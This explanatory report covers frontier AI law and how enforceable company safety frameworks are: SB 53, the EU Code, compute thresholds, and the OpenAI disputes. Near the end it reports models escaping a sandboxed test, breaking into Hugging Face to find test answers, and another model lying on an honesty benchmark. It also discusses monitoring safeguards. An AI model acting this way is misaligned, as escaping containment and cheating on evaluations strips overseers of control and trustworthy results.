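The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy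 of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements and describes any material deviations. Since one requirement is to follow the framework, the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its promises. None of OpenAI's four outside assessors has that assignment. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. This could help clarify who makes the final decision, which Stelling and colleagues found unclear at most companies.

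A company with a weak framework could still pass the audit, because the law does not require the auditor to judge whether a capability threshold is too high or a safeguard too weak. The auditor can, however, recommend better ways to ensure compliance. It is also unclear what a competent audit involves. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but OpenAI said in November 2026 that no standards existed even for embedded evaluation, a closely related practice.

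Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have established a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate the same models in those states and across the country. The argument is convincing for paperwork, since one well-drafted framework could serve in all three states. But the shared standard covers what companies disclose and whether they do what they said they would, so a company can meet it with much weaker safeguards than its rivals have.

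### How the EU Code works

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers these models may pose. Because the Act describes these duties in broad terms, independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted a code that explains how a company can fulfil them. They took several rounds of comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

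Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's summary, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), says providers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

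Companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can point to a recognised method and show that it followed each step. A company that has not signed must first persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. In either case, the Commission can still find that the company broke the Act.

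The Code's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". Like the companies' own policies, this framework sets risk levels and the safeguards that apply if a model reaches each one.

The Code adds requirements that a company cannot remove by rewriting its framework:

- Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
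- Risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has already reached.
- A company may go ahead with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.
- Independent outside evaluators must test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.
- The company must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market.

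These rules are stricter than SB 53, but each company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two signatories could set different levels and both release their models. The Code therefore mostly sets minimum requirements for process, though the AI Office can question a company's criteria in a way no Californian official can under SB 53.

The words "state-of-the-art" could make one company's practice a benchmark for the others. METR (2025) interprets the first commitment as requiring signatories to meet and exceed best practice. If Anthropic showed that a new safeguard worked well and other developers came to accept it, the AI Office could ask a signatory why its framework had nothing comparable. SB 53 is weaker here, since it requires a company to describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices but not to match them.

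Companies now borrow from the law as well. METR's sample framework marks which passages derive from the EU Code, SB 53 or neither. A company that starts from this sample will copy rules that legislators and the Code's drafters took partly from earlier company frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide.

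The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model, order a recall and impose fines. It has had these powers for only a few months, so it is not yet clear how it will treat a signatory that follows the Code's procedures but sets a lenient level of acceptable risk. Until it takes a position on such a case, companies have to judge for themselves how demanding "state-of-the-art" is.

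Proposals in China would put similar duties into national law. In 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would require developers of "critical" AI, including foundation models above a certain scale, to assess risks. The draft has no legal force, but it is evidence of interest in the approach.

### The objection that SB 53 sets no minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, objects that SB 53 does not require an adequate level of safety and lets a company drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. The law's text supports both objections, since a company complies by keeping its current commitments, however weak they are.

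Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. The law did not prevent the change, and from then on Anthropic had to follow only the weaker version. Five months before the change, Anthropic had told California legislators that the law would counter companies' incentives to reduce their safety programmes.

The penalty for breaking a framework may encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer who wants to protect a client from the attorney general has good reason to replace "will" with "may consider", because SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking a precise commitment but none for making a vague one. Stelling and colleagues had already found such wording in frameworks from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the problem.

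Defenders of the design reply that rigid rules would become outdated. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The history of company frameworks gives this argument some support. If California had copied Anthropic's first policy into a statute in 2023, it would have been eight revisions out of date by July 2026. Some revisions corrected thresholds that had proved hard to measure, and a legislature could not have made these changes as quickly.

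That is a good reason not to put technical details into a statute, but a minimum standard doesn't need them. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk would have applied to any technology, and the EU's "state-of-the-art" requirement becomes more demanding as practice improves. However, a company may not know whether a risk is unreasonable until a regulator or court decides, perhaps after it has spent a great deal on the model. SB 53 gives companies more certainty by letting them write the rule, but they may write one that protects the public poorly.

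Disclosure has some value even without a minimum standard. METR, journalists and rival companies could read Anthropic's new policy and criticise it. SB 53 now requires any large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Legislators could strengthen this protection without setting technical rules, for example by requiring companies to give notice before they weaken a commitment.

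### Outside checking as an answer

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, relied on outside checks. If independent experts judged whether a company's safeguards were good enough, the legislature would not have to write the technical standard, and the experts could revise it as models changed.

SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would set its own standards for preventing injury and property damage and check whether developers met them. Certification would be voluntary, but an early version of the bill strongly encouraged it by giving certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm their models had caused.

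This would go further than the audits in Illinois, because the certifier would judge the safeguards themselves as well as the company's compliance with its own rules. It would also create a new risk, because developers could choose among certifiers, and a certifier that depended on their fees might attract business by being lenient. The attorney general could withdraw a body's designation, but the state would need enough expertise to notice lax certification. If it didn't notice, an injured person could lose a lawsuit because of a certificate that should not have been issued.

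AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and let people report misconduct. It also included rules on auditors' independence. It would not by itself have required any developer to commission an audit or meet a minimum level of safety. Its rules would matter most alongside a mandate like the one in Illinois, where developers choose and pay their auditors and the law lets the auditing profession set its own standards.

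## Where do compute thresholds come from, and who follows whom?

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both identify the most advanced models using a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Legislators took the idea of a safety framework from companies, but governments set the compute figures themselves, so companies may be following governments on thresholds.

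### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

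The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of California's 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with a model of the same size.

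Developers can calculate the total compute used to train a model from the number of chips they used, how long the chips ran and how fast. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that companies plan large training runs carefully and can estimate this total in advance. A regulator can therefore apply a compute threshold before there is a model to test, which it cannot do with a capability threshold. The paper recommends using compute only as a first filter, then testing what the model can do to determine which safeguards it needs.

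### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The figure of 10^26 appeared in a policy paper three months before any government used it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) offered it as an example of a level above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper did not represent their employers' views. They made no firm recommendation, but suggested that regulators could exempt every model below 10^26 to spare small companies and universities. The computing alone for a training run of that size would have cost about $100 million.

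President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number. Companies training a model above it had to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety test results. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The match doesn't prove that the White House took the number from the paper. Officials said they wanted a threshold that would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation, as Henshall reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023). A senior official told CIO Dive that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market". At the time, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, the most capable public model, with about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. The officials therefore did consider what companies had built,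 and they set the threshold above it.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary and objects that models already useful for harmful activities fell below it. The officials' explanation only partly answers this criticism, since it gives a reason for putting the line above GPT-4 but not for thinking that serious danger begins there.

According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists estimates that put GPT-4 (2.2 × 10^25) and Google's Gemini 1.5 (5 × 10^25) above the threshold and Anthropic's Claude 2 (3.9 × 10^24) below it.

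It is less clear whether EU lawmakers had particular models in mind. The Commission reportedly told journalists that the figure was aimed at the current generation of frontier models, but that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Gemini. The source is techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a badly reworded copy of a TechCrunch article, so the details may be unreliable.

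California's figure came from earlier government rules. The vetoed SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted. A year later SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure, though it no longer applied federally because President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

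The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of Newsom's working group as inspirations for SB 53. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10^26 as "a standard for additional scrutiny" two months before Newsom signed SB 53.

| Rule | Threshold | Models above it when the rule was made | Status |
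|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None, according to officials | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Several, by outside estimates | In force |
| SB 1047 (California), 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million | None officially reported by July 2024 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California), 2025 | 10^26 | A few, by outside estimates | In force |

### Whether any model meets California's threshold

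GPT-4's training run was already at about a fifth of SB 53's compute threshold in 2023, and Llama 3.1's reached more than a third in 2024. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold, and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) above current training runs. The second claim would put the largest runs at a hundredth of the threshold or less.

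Later models have probably passed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used several times that much training compute. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) report in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put a few models above the line, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and they expected other major developers to cross it soon. These are estimates, but Epoch's would have to be several times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the threshold.

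Brookings' account is also hard to reconcile with its claim. It says five to eight companies fall under California's law, but the law covers only developers that have trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP. The White House chose 10^26 because it excluded every model that existed at the time. Two years later, California used the same figure to regulate companies that had already reached it.

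### The triggers companies wrote for themselves

Companies used compute to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in "effective compute". OpenAI's trial framework that December called for them after a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold rise.

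Effective compute adjusts the raw count of operations for improvements in training methods. If a new method achieves the same performance with half the computation, a run of 10^25 FLOP using that method has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against the old method.

Anthropic published its trigger before Biden's order, so it was not copying the government. Governments did not adopt the company approach either. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises regulators against using effective compute because researchers haven't agreed how to measure it and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress. Companies can use it more easily because they have the internal data.

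Fixed compute multiples have since become less important. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the twofold trigger and covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. Anthropic now publishes its Risk Reports at regular intervals, regardless of how much compute has changed.

Companies mostly follow governments on the 10^26 figure. SB 53 attaches duties to that threshold, so developers have to know whether they have crossed it, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet those duties. But companies had some influence earlier. Their employees contributed to the 2023 paper, and officials in Washington and Brussels used the companies' models as a point of comparison. The influence of the models is better documented, since officials explained the thresholds by reference to existing models.

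A company can also respond to a compute threshold by training its models with just under that amount, a possibility that Henshall's article and Brookings both raise. Training with less compute usually makes a model less capable, which gives companies a reason not to do this, but that reason weakens as training methods improve.

### Model weights and computing clusters

Official rules also cover the security of model weights, though they don't adopt any one company's measures. Biden's order required developers above the threshold to report how they protected their weights, and the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. SB 53 leaves developers to describe their own practices.

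SB 1047 would also have regulated access to computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips used for training. Cluster operators would have had to check whether a customer intended to train a model covered by the bill, with penalties starting at $50,000. Critics objected to these checks, and SB 53 omits them.

### Why compute is becoming a worse measure

Training compute is an indirect measure of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make it more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because each of these links is imperfect.

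Better training methods weaken the connection further, since developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this in 2023 and suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as models improved on standard tests. The US, the EU and California chose fixed numbers that officials or legislators would have to revise.

A fixed threshold can also become too low. When *Training Compute Thresholds* appeared, the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. Computing was getting cheaper too. The paper estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, although it assumed a low rental price for chips. More developers can therefore cross the threshold each year, including some whose models are no longer among the most advanced.

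The EU's compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss capable ones trained with less compute. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above 10^25, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for a higher threshold. That would exclude older models but make it easier for an efficient developer to stay below it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but that the Commission still hadn't committed to one in April 2026.

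DeepSeek is also an awkward case for California's compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that its latest models fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Training-compute thresholds also leave out inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer or tries several solutions. Suppose two companies use identical models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. One limits each answer to a few seconds, while the other lets the model work on a cyberattack for a day. The second system may be much more dangerous, but both have the same training compute and fall below California's threshold.

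*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold regime imposes a duty on inference. It cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute on inference.

California avoids part of this problem by counting compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only the initial training, because re-evaluating every fine-tuned version would be burdensome and later improvements seemed unlikely to let a model skip several generations. California's broader count makes more sense as companies put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, but it still excludes inference.

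Outsiders also struggle to check which models are covered. In 2024, *Data-Centric AI Governance* noted that most well-known commercial models had no published compute figure. SB 53 doesn't require companies to include one in their transparency reports. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, but the Commission depends on the company's own count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical system for verifying such figures in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

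Regulators can partly compensate for a poor threshold. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose one. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It may propose criteria based on capability, but only the legislature can adopt them.

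The US federal government has already moved towards testing capability. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models", as Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) explains. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access 30 days before release.

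This approach is closer to the companies' frameworks, which also start from what a model can do. But the tests are classified, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify, as it can with a FLOP count. The secrecy also makes it hard for other companies and courts to use the result as a reference point.

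## What happens when a company appears to break its own framework?

SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, the AI watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation.

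### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the required score on all three of the company's hacking tests, which covered competition puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers these results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

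A High rating in cybersecurity requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders and, if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, safeguards against misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. OpenAI lists possible safeguards, such as a second AI system that monitors the model's actions, human approval for those actions, and limits on internet access.

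The Midas Project said the misalignment safeguards were missing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The system card supports part of this claim. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet its own requirements for a report on internal risks.

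OpenAI replied that the framework did not require these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In its view, the framework requires them only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI called the existing wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

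The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in the framework, which lists risks in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The phrase OpenAI relies on is in the risk column.

| Text or position | Misalignment safeguards | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards column | Required at the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" | Not mentioned |
| Framework, risk column | Not mentioned | "In conjunction with" it, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could stop the company tracking other risks |
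| System card | Needed only for some models rated High | A condition of the duty |
| Midas Project | Needed for every model rated High and used internally on a large scale | Not a condition, and OpenAI cannot show that the model lacks it |

OpenAI's reading has some support. Misalignment safeguards protect mainly against a model that escapes the company's controls, and the risk column links that danger to long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a highly autonomous model is also rated High.

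But the safeguards column contains no such condition, and an appendix makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. The appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient, with test results as evidence. If a lack of autonomy removed the duty, OpenAI would hardly need to list it as a way of meeting the duty. The more natural reading is that a High rating triggers the duty, which OpenAI can then meet by showing that the model cannot act alone.

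OpenAI could not show this conclusively. It had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The other evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Government testers at CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But it finished none of the harder multi-stage attacks set by the security company Irregular, whose *Model Evaluation* describes persistent weaknesses in long-horizon planning.

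thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argues that OpenAI should have treated autonomy as it treated hacking, and assumed the ability was present because it could not rule it out. The framework does not state that rule for long-range autonomy, which it classes as a subject for research and gives no High or Critical level. Even so, OpenAI was cautious about a rating whose misuse safeguards it had spent months preparing, and less cautious about an ability that would have required safeguards it did not yet have.

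Several critics also rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who examined the company's explanation and found it unconvincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from April 2025, ten months before the dispute, partly supports OpenAI's claim. It concluded that High cybersecurity ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but found it unclear whether long-range autonomy was the crucial capability. Because the review is otherwise hostile to OpenAI, it is good evidence that a careful reader could have doubts, although the critics still have the better argument on the text.

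OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the launch, which SB 53 allowed if it published the change with a justification. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before launching. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

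Other companies have faced similar accusations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two that the Midas Project investigated. In one, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

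Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations covered the update, and later said that Google had run additional ones. All three companies, including OpenAI, defended themselves by disputing what their rules covered, and none said its rule was wrong.

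### Had an OpenAI model already reached "Critical"?

According to OpenAI's account, as reported by KQED, its models escaped an isolated network during an internal hacking test in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

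One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

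A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence that the models can exploit many systems. It involved few targets, and Johnston, who thought the models had probably reached Critical, acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough. OpenAI could argue that a model must also show that it can take deep control of an operating system.

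The incident more closely fits the description of a new attack carried out with only a general goal. The models were trying to pass a test, and they chose the target and planned the break-in themselves. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. That depends on whether OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face were well-defended targets and whether the strategy was new, and the framework defines neither term.

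OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range autonomy. Under both OpenAI's reading of the framework and the Midas Project's, a model with that ability and a High rating needs misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The remaining questions are factual ones about how widely OpenAI was using the models internally and what safeguards it had in place.

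In September, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking features and said Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios. That rating does not settle the question about July, because OpenAI could rate Astra as Critical without conceding that the earlier unreleased model had reached that level.

OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed scaling while it improved its safeguards, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Pausing one form of training for two weeks is less than a halt to development, so if a model had already reached Critical, OpenAI would need to show that it had specified suitable safeguards before it continued. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards in the framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and it announced a rewrite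 in August 2026, the month before Astra's release. OpenAI therefore decides both whether a model has reached the level at which development must stop and what would allow it to resume.

### Who decides what a framework means

Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan wrote about the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation again in July and mentioned no enforcement action. Because an investigation can remain confidential, the office's silence does not mean that it accepts OpenAI's reading.

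The attorney general may not have received a report of the Hugging Face incident under SB 53, because developers send those reports to the Office of Emergency Services and this incident may not have qualified. A loss of control is not reportable if it injures nobody, and the provision on models that deceive their developers has an exception for tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test falls within that exception. Critics could answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the model would deceive its developers.

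A company interprets its framework first, because it has to apply the rules before each release. The attorney general can disagree and sue, but the attorney general's reading does not bind the company until a court accepts it. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before the company releases a model.

A court would first have to identify which framework SB 53 makes binding. Nolan's February article describes the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California, while the July article calls the document voluntary. Both descriptions can be right, since SB 53 enforces promises that a company chose to make. But a company can write a separate document for legal compliance and argue that its other policies fall outside the law. In the replies Nolan reported in February, OpenAI said it had complied and did not make that argument.

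The court would then have to interpret a document that a company wrote for itself and the legislature made enforceable. One approach, from contract law, is to interpret the words against the party that wrote them if their ordinary meaning is unclear, which would favour the state. OpenAI could reply that the state should not punish anyone for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. That objection is usually strong when a government wrote the rule, but weaker when the defendant chose the words and could have changed them.

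Auditors in Illinois will have to decide what a framework requires before they can check whether a company followed it, and New York's new office and the EU's AI Office may reach their own views. OpenAI could therefore face different interpretations of the same sentence in its framework in different jurisdictions.

### Deception law

A company can break the law by making a false statement about its safety practices even if no law required it to adopt those practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

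Privacy policies are the closest comparison. The FTC has repeatedly taken action against companies that broke their published privacy promises, even when no law had required those promises. In 2014, for example, it alleged that Snapchat had misled users by telling them their messages would disappear. Snapchat settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. Suppose a company tells customers that it checks the identity of everyone who uses its hacking tools, but it has stopped doing so. The statement is false, and a bank choosing between suppliers might well have relied on it. If the company instead announces that it will end the checks next month, it has misled nobody. Deception law therefore would not generally stop a company from weakening its policy openly, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

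Ambiguity gives a company less protection here than it might under SB 53. The FTC's policy statement holds a seller responsible if a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false. A customer who read OpenAI's framework in 2025 might reasonably have believed that every model rated High in cybersecurity would have misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. But OpenAI published its own interpretation when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would be harder to show that the company misled anyone after that.

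The FTC may also have difficulty showing that the promise mattered to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer supervises models internally, though a government department or hospital might. The FTC usually cannot obtain a fine for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it seeks an order forbidding the conduct, and the company risks fines if it later breaks that order.

SB 53's own ban on misleading statements applies whether or not a statement affects consumers' choices. It could cover OpenAI's statement that it was "confident in our compliance" if that proved false, unless OpenAI had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. That exception covers only what a company says, so an honest mistake about the framework would not excuse a failure to follow it.

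Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. An inquiry is a search for information, not an allegation. The official's confirmation does not show that the FTC is comparing the companies' conduct with their frameworks, although the agency would have a reason to do so under deception law.

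### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

thezvi sees a drawback in using SB 53 against OpenAI: it punishes the company for making a good commitment and for being honest about not having met it. A rival that never promised misalignment safeguards could release a similar model without facing the same claim. A company might respond by keeping its promises more carefully, or by making vaguer ones.

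A simple example shows when a vaguer promise becomes attractive. A company can write either "we will check every customer's identity" or "we may check customers' identities where appropriate". Suppose the precise promise attracts cautious customers worth $3 million and the vague one attracts $1 million. The state has a 20% chance of proving a breach of the precise promise, but only a 2% chance with the vague one. The expected value of each promise is:

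expected value = gain from the promise − chance of a proven breach × cost of that breach

If a breach costs only $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the precise promise is worth $2.8 million and the vague one $0.98 million, so the company should make the precise promise. But a proven breach may also lead to legal fees, lost contracts and a delayed product. If these raise the total cost to $15 million, the precise promise is worth nothing and the vague one $0.7 million. With these numbers, the vague promise is worth more once a breach costs over about $11 million.

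The company could instead spend $500,000 on better checks, as the law is meant to encourage, and reduce the chance of a proven breach from 20% to 5%. If a breach still cost $15 million, the precise promise would then be worth $1.75 million, more than the vague one. Enforcement therefore discourages precise promises mainly when a company cannot reliably keep them at a reasonable cost. Promises about misalignment may be among these, since OpenAI still lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy.

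SB 53's fines are probably too small to affect the largest companies' decisions by themselves. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion at the time and Anthropic's reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year. thezvi writes that he would not delay GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day to avoid a few million dollars in fines. He thinks the law's main advantage is that critics can publicly say a company appears to have broken the law. That accusation may hurt a company more than the fine, and the risk of it also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises.

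Anthropic offers the best evidence that companies have responded this way. According to Gallagher, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. The framework sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic therefore took on fewer legal obligations than if it had submitted its existing policy. Gallagher writes for the group that accused OpenAI, but the timing and the difference in detail between the two documents support her interpretation.

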